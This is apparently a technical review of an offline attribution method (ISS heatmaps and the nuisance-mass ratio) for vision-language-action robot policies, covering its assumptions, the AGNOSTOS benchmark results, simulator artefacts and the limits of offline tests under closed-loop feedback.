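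Comparing individual actions under the same noise detects the collision course, but it wrongly registers a large change when the routes swap. Every action moves by 20 centimetres, even though the policy still goes left half the time and right half the time, so the distribution has not changed. A mask is more likely to flip only the noise samples close to the boundary between the routes than to swap them all, but even one flip can distort a heatmap. It adds 20² = 400 to the total of every region hidden by that mask, while 99 masks that each move the gripper by 1 centimetre add at most 99 between them.

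Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes the policy has one dominant course of action, and that the ISS can be invalid when it does not. To support this assumption, they plot the gripper's recorded paths for four of the 41 tasks and describe them as following a single trend without branching. However, these paths come from recorded episodes, so they do not show how the policy's own actions are distributed. The assumption is probably least secure on unfamiliar tasks, where the policy is most likely to have several competing courses of action.

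A tester can still use the squared action change, but not as a distance between distributions. With the noise held fixed, it measures how far the edit moved the action for that noise, which is the immediate effect that an offline test can identify.

### Dividing the image into regions

To calculate the NMR, the tester first has to decide which parts of the image matter. Zhang and colleagues divide it into three types of region:

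- *Action-critical regions* show the robot itself, meaning the arm and the gripper.
- *Environmental support regions* show the objects involved in the task and the structures it needs, such as a table or a rack.
- *Nuisance regions* show everything that does not physically interact with the task, such as the colour of the background wall, reflections and distracting objects.

In the jar task, the arm is action-critical, the jar, lid and table are support, and the wall is nuisance. The demonstration on Zhang and colleagues' project page groups the task objects with the arm rather than with the table. This does not change the NMR, because both groupings have the same nuisance region.

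They state that an ideal expert's action depends only on the robot and the support regions:

$$\pi^*(a \mid X) = \pi^*(a \mid X_{\text{act}}, X_{\text{sup}}).$$

They call these two regions together a *Markov blanket* of the action. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables that contains all the available information about it.

The equation, like their verdict that a dependence is spurious, is only as good as the labels they gave the parts of the image. A mug that plays no part in the task may still stand in the arm's way, and a policy should not lose marks for steering round it as an expert would. Labelling by object also handles light poorly. A reflection on the jar is by definition a nuisance, but an object mask would ordinarily include it in the jar, so the policy could rely on that reflection without raising its NMR.

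Real recordings have no simulator to supply exact outlines, so a tester would usually have to get outlines from a segmentation model. Zhang and colleagues warn that the model's errors would pass directly into the NMR.

### Calculating the NMR

Let H be the set of highest-scoring places on the heatmap, chosen with a cutoff of k%. The NMR is the fraction of H that lies in the nuisance region, averaged over inputs:

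$$\mathrm{NMR@}k = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\frac{|H \cap \Omega_{\text{nuis}}|}{|H|}\right].$$

The NMR ranges from 0, when none of the highest-scoring area is background, to 1, when all of it is. Zhang and colleagues mainly use a cutoff of 10%, which they write as nmr@10.

Zhang and colleagues describe the top 10% in two ways. In the definition, H contains the places that account for the top 10% of the total score. In the appendix, they rank the pixels and take the highest-scoring ones, which suggests 10% of the pixels. The project page also describes a "Top-10%" heatmap. The appendix on the comparison methods gives a third calculation, which has no cutoff and divides the total score in the nuisance region by the total score of the whole image. Their lay summary for the conference is closest to this version, since it describes measuring how much of the influence on the action comes from irrelevant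 parts of the scene.

These can give very different results. Suppose a heatmap has 20 cells of equal size:

| Cells | Number | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Gripper | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Table and rest of the arm | 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Wall beside the lid | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rest of the wall | 11 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

The scores add up to 10. Ten per cent of the 20 cells is two cells, the lid and the wall beside it, so the NMR by area is 0.5. Ten per cent of the total score is 1.0, and the lid alone scores more than that, so the NMR by score is 0. Without a cutoff, the wall accounts for 4.2 of the 10 points, so the NMR is 0.42.

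Now suppose that 0.2 of every cell's score is there only because each mask also hides many other cells. If we subtract this excess, the two versions that use a cutoff stay at 0.5 and 0. The version without a cutoff falls from 0.42 to 0.30, because the wall covers more than half of the image and so contained most of the excess. Selecting by area is the safest of the three because it depends only on the ranking, and it is the most natural reading of how the appendix computes the published values.

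Even selection by area can include background that the policy ignores. Ten per cent of a 7 × 7 grid is about five cells. If a policy relied only on a lid that filled one cell, the other four would have to be cells that don't matter. Suppose 30 of the remaining 48 cells show the wall, and all 48 have the same expected score. The four are then chosen by chance, and on average 2.5 of them show the wall, which gives an average NMR of 0.5 for a policy that ignores the wall. If the masks have smooth edges, the extra area will come mainly from the lid's surroundings, and the NMR will depend on whether those are table or wall.

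The coarse grid has a similar effect at the edges of objects. A cell that contains half the lid and a piece of wall gets a high score because hiding the cell hides that half of the lid. The piece of wall then counts as important background.

The expected NMR of an uninformative heatmap is the nuisance region's share of the image. An NMR of 0.3 would be well below chance if the background filled 70% of the view and above chance if it filled 20%. The paper does not report these shares. In every disturbance test on the jar task, the wrist camera had the lowest NMR. The shares could explain part of the difference between cameras, because the gripper and the jar usually fill more of a wrist camera's view than of a front camera's.

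The NMR also discards the size of the action changes. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the NMR unchanged, so a policy whose motion changes slightly when the wall disappears can have the same NMR as one that drops the jar. A policy that barely uses its cameras would have a heatmap of mostly noise and an NMR close to the background's share of the image, so it would look like a policy that relies on the background. Reporting the average action change alongside the NMR would distinguish the two.

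### Settings that the paper leaves unclear

The largest remaining ambiguity is how much of the image each mask hides. The algorithm and the proof define p as the probability of keeping a region, so p = 0.3 hides 70% of the image. But in the section on choosing the settings, Zhang and colleagues call p the masking probability, so p = 0.3 would hide only 30%. In the two-region example, hiding each region with probability 0.3 instead of 0.7 would lower the wall's score from 0.7 to 0.3 and its share of the uncorrected total from 41% to 23%. Hiding less of the image also keeps the altered input closer to what the policy saw in training.

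Their comparison of settings does not show whether p is the share hidden or the share kept. They measured the action change for every combination of five values of p and four values of N. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 should usually increase the action change if p is the share hidden, and decrease it if p is the share kept. With 100 masks on unseen tasks, the action change was 7.5 × 10⁻³ at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.5, and 6.4 × 10⁻³ at p = 0.3.

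The effect of N is puzzling too. Drawing more masks should make the average more precise without moving it up or down. But at p = 0.3, the reported average over seen and unseen tasks goes from 5.5 × 10⁻³ with 50 masks to 3.7 with 100, 4.1 with 150 and 5.3 with 200, with spreads of 0.1 to 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues chose N = 100 and p = 0.3 because that combination changed the actions least. According to the project page, the interventions should not stop the policy from generating correct actions. This is a sensible precaution against unrealistic inputs, but it doesn't test whether the heatmap is accurate. A mask that hid nothing would meet the criterion perfectly without showing what the policy relies on. A more direct check would be to compute the heatmap twice with different random masks and see whether the two agree.

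The score also depends on the choice of reference action, $a^*$. In the algorithm, $a^*$ is the policy's own action on the unaltered frame, so the score measures action change. In the proof, $a^*$ is the ground-truth action, which would make the score measure action error. Suppose the demonstrator turned the wrist by 10 degrees, but the policy turns it by 30 because of the wall, and by 10 when the wall is hidden. The squared change from the policy's own action is 400, so the wall correctly gets a high score. If the demonstration is the reference instead, the squared error with the wall hidden is 0, and the region that caused the mistake looks harmless. The unbiasedness proof works for either reference because it does not depend on what L measures. The algorithm and the implementation formula both use the policy's own action, which is the right reference for measuring what the policy relies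 on.

The paper also does not specify whether every run reused the same generation noise. Fresh noise in each run would raise every region's score by about the same amount on average. The expected order of the regions would stay the same, but random variation could easily swap regions whose scores differ only slightly.

The paper also has smaller gaps. The robot carries out only half of each action chunk, but the formula for $\delta_k$ does not specify whether it covers the whole chunk. The definition also scores the words of the instruction by replacing each with an average text embedding, but the algorithm alters only images, and it blurs pixels instead of using average embeddings. The paper links to a code repository, and anyone repeating the method should take these settings from the code that produced the results, not from the text.

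### Computing cost

Scoring one frame with 100 masks takes 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long as a single run of the policy. This includes generating the masks and running the altered images through the graphics card in batches. The time grows in proportion to the number of masks, from 2.59 seconds for 50 to 10.36 seconds for 200, and hardly depends on p.

Testing every image patch separately would require 768 runs per frame instead of 100, because each of the three views has 16 × 16 patches. At the same speed per run, that would take about 40 seconds. The 7 × 7 grid is faster but gives a coarser map, because each cell covers about five patches.

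The policy makes a new decision every 0.4 seconds, so the ISS is about 13 times too slow to monitor a robot while it works. It is fast enough for recordings, since scoring all 25 decisions in a ten-second episode would take a little over two minutes. Zhang and colleagues suggest approximating the score from the policy's gradients, which would need only one or two passes through the network per frame.

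## The AGNOSTOS experiment and where a simulator still enters it

Zhang and colleagues tested the ISS and the NMR on AGNOSTOS, a benchmark that measures how well robot policies carry out tasks they were not trained on. They found that π0.5 succeeded less often on tasks where its NMR was higher. The heatmaps came from offline interventions, but measuring the success rates required 5,125 rollouts in a simulator.

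### The tasks and the policy

*Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025) introduced AGNOSTOS, whose tasks come from RLBench, a large collection of simulated tasks for a single robot arm. Each policy trains on 18 tasks, with 200 demonstrations of each, and then attempts 23 others. The 13 Level 1 tasks each share a kind of object or motion with the training tasks, such as a cup or stacking. The other 10 tasks form Level 2 and have neither kind of overlap with the training tasks.

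Each RLBench task has one or more variations, which usually change the target object or its colour, and every trial moves the objects to new positions. The 18 training tasks have 249 variations, according to *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026). Trials on training tasks therefore test whether the policy can handle new arrangements of a familiar task, while trials on unseen tasks test whether it can do a task without any demonstrations of it.

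Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on the 3,600 demonstrations with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. Training took 1,000 steps of 64 samples each, or about 18 samples per demonstration. For evaluation they had 575 recorded episodes of the unseen tasks, 25 per task. They also ran 25 trials of all 41 tasks under each of five random seeds, with these results:

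| Tasks | Number | Success rate (± standard deviation across seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | 18 | 59.07% ± 0.58 |
| Unseen, Level 1 | 13 | 28.74% ± 1.97 |
| Unseen, Level 2 | 10 | 16.96% ± 1.21 |

They report an average of 24.00% for π0.5 across all unseen tasks. Averaging their per-task figures gives 23.6% for the unseen tasks and 59.6% for the seen ones, but the differences from their reported averages are too small to matter. In the paper that introduced AGNOSTOS, π0 averaged about 17.5% on the unseen tasks and the best method averaged 30.1%, so π0.5's result is ordinary for this benchmark.

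The averages hide large differences between tasks. π0.5 pulled a USB stick out of a computer, a Level 2 task, in 98.4% of trials, but averaged 7.9% on the other nine Level 2 tasks. It also failed all 125 trials of three tasks it had trained on: putting a ring on a peg, placing cups on a holder and fitting a shape into a sorter.

### The correlation between NMR and success

Zhang and colleagues computed an NMR and a success rate for each combination of task and seed, which gave 205 points. With an NMR cutoff of 10%, the Pearson correlation between the two was −0.77. A straight line fitted to the points would account for 59% of the variation in success.

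In their lay summary, Zhang and colleagues write that robots relying more on irrelevant visual details were less successful in new environments. Their experiment supports a narrower claim because they tested only one policy, so the correlation compares tasks rather than robots. Also, 18 of the 41 tasks were not new to that policy.

The surroundings may not have been new either. Every RLBench task uses the same basic scene, an arm fixed to a wooden table under three lights (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019, *RLBench*). The software can randomise textures, but Zhang and colleagues do not mention using this option. If the background stayed the same, π0.5 could not have learned to tell jar-closing from drawer-opening by the colour of the wall, and a new wall cannot explain why it failed on unseen tasks. Distracting objects and shadows do differ between tasks, so relying on those could still cause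 failures.

The 205 points are also less informative than 205 independent points would be, because results on seen tasks barely differ between seeds. On 13 of the 18 seen tasks, π0.5 had exactly the same success rate under all five seeds. This is expected for tasks it always or never completes, but it also put groceries in the cupboard in exactly 7 of 25 trials under every seed. If trials were independent and succeeded 28% of the time, the chance of five identical counts would be less than one in 2,000. Three other tasks, with success rates of 20% or 28%, also had the same rate under every seed. Perhaps each seed used the same 25 scenes.

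The correlation of −0.77 is clearly negative whether the data are treated as 205 independent points or as 41, one per task. The 95% confidence interval would run from −0.82 to −0.71 with 205 points and from −0.87 to −0.61 with 41.

The gap between seen and unseen tasks also cannot fully account for the correlation of −0.77 between the NMR and the published success rates. If the NMR had one value for every seen task and a higher value for every unseen one, the correlation would be about −0.49. The NMR must therefore also correlate with success within at least one of the two groups.

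Zhang and colleagues tried cutoffs of 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, and chose 10% because it gave the strongest correlation. They describe the correlations at 1% and 20% as only slightly weaker, so choosing the best cutoff made the result look somewhat stronger but does not explain the correlation. A new test could fix the cutoff at 10% in advance and use a different policy.

### What else could produce the correlation

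Failure could raise the NMR, rather than a high NMR causing failure. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether the NMR values in the correlation came from recorded demonstrations or from the policy's own rollouts. Their opening illustration compares failed and successful attempts at stacking cups, which suggests that at least some heatmaps came from rollouts. If the gripper misses the jar and drifts away, the wrist camera shows mostly background, so more of the highest-scoring area will fall on the background even if it has no effect on the policy's actions. Using demonstrations for every task would avoid this problem, because the policy's failures could not change the frames.

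Task difficulty could also affect both quantities. None of the 19 policies and policy versions in the AGNOSTOS paper exceeded 1.3% success on putting an umbrella in a stand or 2.0% on putting books on a shelf, and π0.5 scored 0% and 1.6% on these tasks. Two quite different policies, RVT and D4R, removed the USB stick in 89.3% and 98.7% of trials, although both averaged only about 11% across Level 2. Some tasks are evidently hard or easy for almost any policy, while others depend more on the policy, such as the fridge task, where success ranged from 0% to 85.3%.

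A difficult task can have a high NMR without the policy relying on the background. A small target is hard to grasp and also fills less of the image, so more of the highest-scoring area falls on the background. On an unfamiliar task, the policy may be close to switching between several movements, so small changes to the image change its output and make the heatmap noisy. At the settings Zhang and colleagues chose, masking changed the actions by an average of 1.0 × 10⁻³ on seen tasks and 6.4 × 10⁻³ on unseen ones. The size of the action change might therefore also predict success, without sorting the image into regions, but Zhang and colleagues do not compare the two predictors.

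To see how much difficulty could explain, let N be the NMR, S success and D some measure of difficulty. The correlation between N and S that remains after accounting for D is

$$r_{NS\cdot D} = \frac{r_{NS} - r_{ND}\,r_{SD}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ND}^2)(1-r_{SD}^2)}}.$$

If task difficulty correlated at 0.8 with the NMR and at −0.8 with success, controlling for difficulty would shrink the correlation between the NMR and success from −0.77 to −0.36. At 0.88 and −0.88, it would shrink to about zero. Nobody has reported these values for AGNOSTOS, but a tester could estimate them by using other policies' success on each task as the measure of difficulty. The background's share of the image would be another useful control.

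Zhang and colleagues plan to test other policies and benchmarks. The method assumes one dominant course of action, is slow, and needs accurate outlines. They also warn that the scores are approximate, do not certify a policy's reasoning, and should be used alongside other kinds of evaluation.

### Comparisons with cheaper heatmaps

Zhang and colleagues compared the ISS with two other heatmaps that need only a single run of the image encoder. One is the attention map from the encoder's last block. The other is the *token norm*, which scores each image patch by the length of its vector in the encoder's output.

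In the robustness test, they added noise to the nuisance regions and measured the cosine similarity between each resulting heatmap and the original, where 1 means the two have the same pattern. They used the 200 episodes, about 5% of the total, in which noise over the whole image had changed the policy's actions least.

| Heatmap | Cosine similarity | Action change |
|---|---|---|
| ISS | 0.995 | 0.002 |
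| Attention | 0.959 | 0.002 |
| Token norm | 0.999 | 0.011 |

Zhang and colleagues call the ISS optimal because it combines high similarity with a small action change. But the action change does not depend on the heatmap. Given the same noisy image and generation noise, the policy computes the same action whichever heatmap the tester draws, so all three rows should have the same value for action change. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the token norm's value is more than five times larger. Only similarity compares the heatmaps, and on that measure the token norm ranks first and the ISS second.

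A similarity of 0.995 is also less impressive than it looks, because uncorrected scores are high even for regions that don't matter. Suppose only one cell of the 7 × 7 grid matters, and it scores 1 while the other 48 score 0.7 each. A second heatmap that gave the 1 to a different cell would still have a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the first. Subtracting each heatmap's average score before comparing them would solve this, but the paper does not report doing so.

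The fidelity test measured whether a heatmap changes more when the action changes more. Zhang and colleagues applied the texture, warping and patches edits to the nuisance regions of 1,000 randomly chosen episodes. The correlations between the two changes were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for the ISS; 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention; and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40 for the token norm. The paper's text and figure caption list the edits in different orders, so it is unclear which value belongs to which edit, but the ISS has the highest correlation for all three.

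The ISS has a built-in advantage in tracking the policy's output because it consists of action changes, while the other two heatmaps come from the image encoder alone. If an edit barely alters the encoder's activity but the action expert amplifies the difference, only the ISS can show it. A more demanding comparison would include other methods that run the whole policy.

The patches edit gives the ISS a further advantage because both use the same kind of random masking. This overlap does not account for the ISS's lead, however, because the texture and warping edits produced the same ranking.

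A heatmap could get a perfect fidelity score by changing at the right times and still highlight the wrong regions. A tester could check for this by hiding the highest-scoring regions first and seeing whether the action changes faster than when regions are hidden at random. Jain and colleagues used this check on their maps for image classifiers.

### What RLBench contributed

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, "strictly offline" describes only the intervention, in which the tester edits an image and runs the policy again without simulating physics. The experiment still used the RLBench simulator to generate the recorded episodes, replay them to outline the regions in each frame, and run the rollouts that gave the success rates.

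A motion planner generated the demonstrations by moving the arm through waypoints set by the designer of each RLBench task. James and colleagues value this method because it supplies unlimited demonstrations. But the recordings contain the situations a planner gets into, which may include few of the hesitations and corrections a human operator would make. π0.5 learned from these paths, and an offline test on them measures its reactions only along such paths.

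James and colleagues say they cannot claim full photorealism or generally realistic physics. For example, the grasp function in PyRep, a library RLBench builds on, attaches a detected object to the gripper to "fake" a grasp. *Object Grasping through python*, a thread on the simulator's support forum, recommends the same approach to users who do not need realistic grasping, because good grasps are hard to simulate.

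Zhang and colleagues do not say whether their rollouts used this function. If they did, an object could not slip once the gripper held it. For example, if blurring the wall moved the gripper 3 millimetres off centre as it picked up the lid, a real lid might tilt and fall, but the simulated lid would stay attached and the trial could still succeed. The rollouts would then understate how much such a shift matters.

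The success check is also a simplification. In the task of lifting a lid off a saucepan, a trial succeeds if a proximity sensor detects the lid while the gripper is holding it. If the lid stays just outside the sensor's range, the trial counts as a failure, just as it would if the robot had never touched the lid.

Control matters more in this experiment than in some others that use RLBench. In *Q-attention* (2021), the policy chooses the gripper's next position and a planner moves the arm there, which the paper justifies by the benchmark's limited dynamics. π0.5 instead sends joint angles 20 times a second, so its success depends on how closely the simulated joints follow those commands.

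Even the images can differ between recordings and rollouts. RLBench renders at 128 × 128 pixels by default. According to its documentation, changing this setting resizes the stored images, which can leave small artefacts that live images lack. A policy trained on resized recordings would receive slightly different images in its rollouts.

The table shows where each kind of artefact could enter. "Inherited" means an artefact may already be in the recorded frame or in the policy's training, but the intervention cannot add a new one.

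| Artefact | Recording | Intervention | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact, including simplified grasps | Yes | Inherited | Yes |
| Numerics | Yes, and in the replay | Inherited | Yes |
| Control | Yes | Inherited | Yes |
| Rendering | Yes | Inherited | Yes |
| Scripted demonstrations | Yes | Inherited | Through training |
| Success check | If it decides which episodes to keep | No | Yes |

An inherited artefact cannot cause an action change by itself. The replay needs more care because, if it drifted from the original episode, the outlines would no longer match the stored images, and part of the lid could count as background.

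The rollouts column matters most for the correlation of −0.77, because every point in that correlation includes a simulated success rate. A contact fault that made one group of tasks fail more often could strengthen or weaken the correlation without changing any heatmap. Imprecision in the policy is a more likely explanation than a contact fault for the three training tasks with 0% success. All three involve fitting or placing objects precisely, where such faults might be expected, but the planner had produced 200 demonstrations of each in the same simulator, so the simulator allows them to succeed.

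### Recordings from a real robot

Recordings from a real robot would remove the simulator from the first column of the table. The objects would have moved under real forces, and the images would come from real cameras. If a person had controlled the arm, the episodes would also include human pauses and corrections. The tester could then learn what the policy relies on in the kind of image the policy will see when deployed, which a test on RLBench frames cannot establish.

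Checking whether the NMR predicts success would still require rollouts. Repeating all 5,125 rollouts on a real robot would take about 346 hours at the manual pace that Sandhu and colleagues measured, not counting the work of building the 41 tasks. Using one seed instead of five would cut this to about 69 hours and lose little on tasks where results barely differ between seeds. Dropping tasks would lose more, because the precision of the correlation depends mainly on the number of tasks.

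With real recordings, the outlines would also have to come from a segmentation model, which introduces an error that simulated recordings don't have. Zhang and colleagues add that even the wording of the segmentation prompt could affect the NMR.

Suppose the highest-scoring area contains 100 pixels, of which 50 show the gripper, 30 the lid and 20 the wall. The NMR is then 0.2. If the segmentation model mislabels the lid as background, the NMR rises to 0.5, although neither the policy nor the heatmap has changed.

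A segmentation model may more often miss small, shiny or partly hidden objects, which may also be harder to grasp. These mistakes would raise the NMR on tasks where the robot fails more, even for a policy that ignores the background, whereas random mistakes would mostly add noise. To guard against this bias, someone who does not know the success rates could check the outlines on a sample of frames from every task.

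## What recorded episodes cannot show

A test that uses recordings from a real robot needs no simulator, but the recorded frames still don't change in response to the policy's actions. As a result, two policies can have the same offline score and behave very differently once a robot carries out their actions. Zhang and colleagues deliberately exclude the effects of feedback, but they do not list this among the method's limitations.

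### How feedback enlarges a small effect

Suppose a gripper should stay above the centre of a lid, and let s be its distance from the centre in centimetres. At each step the policy corrects a fraction k of this error. Blurring the wall adds a constant push d to every movement, so

$$s_{t+1} = s_t - k s_t + d.$$

On any recorded frame, the policy moves the gripper by −ks with the sharp wall and by −ks + d with the blurred one. Blurring the wall therefore changes the action by d, whatever the values of s and k. If d = 0.1, an offline test gives a change of 0.1 for every policy of this kind.

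In a rollout that starts at the centre, the error after n steps is

$$s_n = \frac{d}{k}\left(1 - (1-k)^n\right),$$

which settles at d/k as long as k is between 0 and 2.

| Share of the error corrected per step (k) | Offline action change | Error after 5 steps | Error after 20 steps | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 cm | 0.19 cm | 0.20 cm | 0.2 cm |
| 0.05 | 0.1 cm | 0.45 cm | 1.28 cm | 2.0 cm |
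| 0 | 0.1 cm | 0.50 cm | 2.00 cm | No limit |

Two policies can therefore have equal offline scores even if one corrects half its error at each step and the other corrects only a twentieth (k = 0.05). If the grasp tolerates an error of half a centimetre, the second policy exceeds that tolerance on the sixth step. At 0.4 seconds per step, that happens after 2.4 seconds, so even a rollout would not reveal the problem if the task ended sooner.

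The direction of the push matters as much as its size. If the blur pushes the gripper alternately left and right by 0.1 centimetres per frame, the mean squared action change is the same as before, but with k = 0.05 the error never exceeds 0.1 centimetres because the pushes largely cancel. A tester can tell these cases apart by reporting the signed average of the changes over consecutive frames as well as their size.

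A tester can also estimate k from the recording. Moving the lid one centimetre in every camera view should change the action by 0.5 centimetres for one policy and by 0.05 for the other. Dividing d by the estimated k predicts the final error if the arm moves as commanded and the policy corrects large errors in the same proportion as small ones. It is hard to check whether the policy does this, because the recording may contain no frames with the gripper two centimetres off course. Neither the ISS nor the NMR includes such a measurement.

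### Compounding error

Research on imitation learning has dealt with a harsher form of this problem for years. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of imitating an expert can grow with the square of the task's length. Their result concerns action error, not action change. Let ε be the probability that the policy π chooses a wrong action in the states that the expert π* visits, T the number of steps, and J the expected total cost when each step costs at most 1. Then

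$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon.$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition for how errors compound. A policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never recovers, it loses that step and every later one. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and episodes of $T = 100$ steps, a test on the expert's recorded states would find an average of 0.1 wrong actions per episode, but a policy that never recovers would lose an average of 4.9 steps. Doubling the episode length raises the loss to 18.8 steps, nearly four times as many.

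The damage can be almost as large when the policy recovers from its mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. The program receives the correct previous item in training (teacher forcing) but its own previous prediction in use. By the paper's formula, a program that makes one mistake per thousand items in training can make 47 per thousand in use.

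Whether a policy ends up nearer 0.1 or 4.9 depends on how easily someone could repair its mistakes. Ross and colleagues give a second bound,

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \varepsilon,$$

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can put things right within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. But in this formula ε is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches. Recordings of the expert supply the error rate for the quadratic bound, and only the policy's own rollouts supply the one for the linear bound.

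These are worst cases, not forecasts for π0.5, but they show why the same offline result can accompany such different outcomes. If blurring the wall turns a right action into a wrong one on one frame in a thousand, the robot may correct the error at the next step, or it may knock the jar off the table and fail for the rest of the episode.

### A response that does not redirect the arm

Feedback can also make an offline effect disappear. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang and colleagues tested the same four policies on recorded states and in rollouts, and got results that seem to conflict.

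The offline test used one successful rollout per policy on a LIBERO-Object task, with a saved copy of everything the policy received each time it computed a new action chunk. Each policy then recomputed its actions with altered instructions but the same images, robot state, generation noise and any stored history. The robot never carried out the new actions. Naming another visible object changed the predicted actions in all four policies, so by this test they were sensitive to the instruction.

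In the rollouts, Jiang and colleagues again asked for another visible and reachable object. They noted which object the arm made a committed move towards and whether it completed the task with that object. Two of the policies, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, learned to predict video as well as actions.

| Setting | Policy | Went for requested object | Went for original object | Completed with requested object | Completed with original object |
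|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% | 90.8% |

No policy went for the requested object in more than 13.0% of trials. Trials on a real robot in six scenes gave similar results to the simulated ones, so the low rates are unlikely to be a simulator artefact.

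A policy can respond to an instruction without following it, as the equation for the gripper shows. Suppose the scene pulls the arm back towards the path to the original object with k = 0.5, and the requested object stands 10 centimetres to one side. If the new word adds a push of 0.1 centimetres per step, an offline test correctly detects it, but the arm settles only 0.2 centimetres off its usual path and picks up the wrong object. The word would have to push by 5 centimetres per step to hold the arm over the requested object. Jiang and colleagues did not measure these quantities, so this is only one possible way to reconcile their two results.

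An instruction can affect whether a policy succeeds without directing its actions. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success rate on the original LIBERO-Object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. The unrelated sentence disrupted the policy but didn't describe anything it could have done instead.

The offline evidence in this comparison is limited to one episode per policy, and in each the arm was on its way to the original object. In the later frames the gripper may already have been holding that object, and even a policy that follows instructions perfectly might then respond unusually. Frames from before the arm starts towards either object would give a fairer test of whether the predicted motion turns towards the requested one, but only a rollout can show whether the arm reaches it.

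### States that only mistakes produce

An offline test averages over the recorded states, so it gives no evidence about states missing from the recordings. Demonstrations of jar-closing contain few frames in which the gripper has missed the lid and closed beside it. A policy that ignores the wall in every ordinary frame might still rely on it after such a miss.

*WorldToken* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that had to put three coloured blocks in order by swapping two at a time and pressing a button after each swap. The robot's policy mostly got the order of the swaps right. Its main failures began when it misplaced a block, after which it stalled without correcting the mistake. Successful demonstrations would contain few examples of a misplaced block, so testing the policy on them would reveal little about what it does after misplacing one.

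Better recordings can fill much of this gap. The tester can save the policy's own rollouts, including the failures, and use frames from them in the offline test. Researchers already collect such data for training. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), introduced by Ross and colleagues, the policy acts, an expert supplies the right action for each state it reached, and the policy retrains on all the data collected so far. In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran a humanoid robot for 100 attempts per task and added these attempts to the training data without asking an expert for corrections. They labelled short stretches of movement instead of whole attempts, so a good movement in a failed attempt still counted as good. After two rounds, the policy succeeded almost every time and did things that were not in the demonstrations.

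A tester who uses such recordings has to collect new ones after each retraining, because the retrained policy makes different mistakes. DAgger repeats its collection step for the same reason. The recordings also contain only the mistakes that the policy makes in front of a sharp wall. The policy may make other mistakes when the wall is blurred, and to record those, the tester has to run rollouts with the blur, which is already a closed-loop test.

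Recordings of the blurred rollouts are still useful, because the tester can compute the policy's action on each frame with and without the blur. The difference between the two actions is the blur's immediate effect in a state the blur helped bring about. If that difference is small but the gripper is far off course, the drift built up earlier.

Recovery is harder to test because it takes several decisions. On a frame with a misplaced block, an offline test can show whether the policy's next motion is toward the block and whether editing the input changes that, but not whether the gripper will grasp the block or the policy will stall three decisions later. A recording of a successful recovery shows that one sequence of actions worked, but an edited input may produce a different sequence, so only a closed-loop test can show whether the policy completes the recovery.

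### Contact, force and delay

The policy outputs commands, and what the robot does depends on its motors, its controllers and what it touches. Chen and colleagues point out that the same action chunk can have different physical results depending on how well the controller tracks it, how much the joints yield under load, how long signals are delayed and what the hand touches. In one of their tasks, the humanoid steadies a cup carrier with one hand and inserts a bottle with the other, and small errors make the bottle collide, tilt or miss.

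An edit that shifts the robot's hand by 3 millimetres hardly matters while the hand is carrying a bottle through the air, but it may jam the bottle against the rim of a carrier. The offline action change is the same in both cases. Force readings in the recordings would help the tester find the frames with contact and report them separately. But those readings come from the action the robot took during recording, and no recording contains the force that the altered action would have produced. Finding that force requires a real robot or a simulator whose simulated contacts the tester trusts, and using a simulator brings back the faults that the offline test was meant to avoid.

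An offline test cannot show the effects of delay, because the recorded frame stays fixed while the policy computes. A real scene can change during that time. Zhang and colleagues' policy takes 0.079 seconds to compute an action chunk. At 20 actions per second, a robot that doesn't pause would carry out one or two actions in that time.

Such a delay can decide whether the arm settles at all. Take a policy that corrects 1.2 times its error at each step. It overshoots slightly and settles within a few steps. If it acts on an image that is one step old, the rule for its position becomes

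$$s_{t+1} = s_t - k s_{t-1} + d,$$

which is stable only for k below 1. With k = 1.2, the gripper swings from side to side, and each step makes the swings about 10% larger. Blurring the wall changes the action by d in either case, so the offline result is the same for an arm that settles and an arm that shakes itself off target.

If the time stamps are accurate, a tester can simulate delay by replacing the current image with the one from one step earlier, keeping the joint readings up to date, and measuring how much the action changes. This shows how sensitive the policy is to old images, but it can't show the growing swings that delay can cause, because those appear only when the actions affect later observations.

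### Memory across frames

If a policy has memory, an edit to one frame can affect its decisions long after that frame. The block-sorting policy stored up to 608 past observations, covering about 146 seconds, so a wall blurred in a single frame can influence its decisions for more than two minutes.

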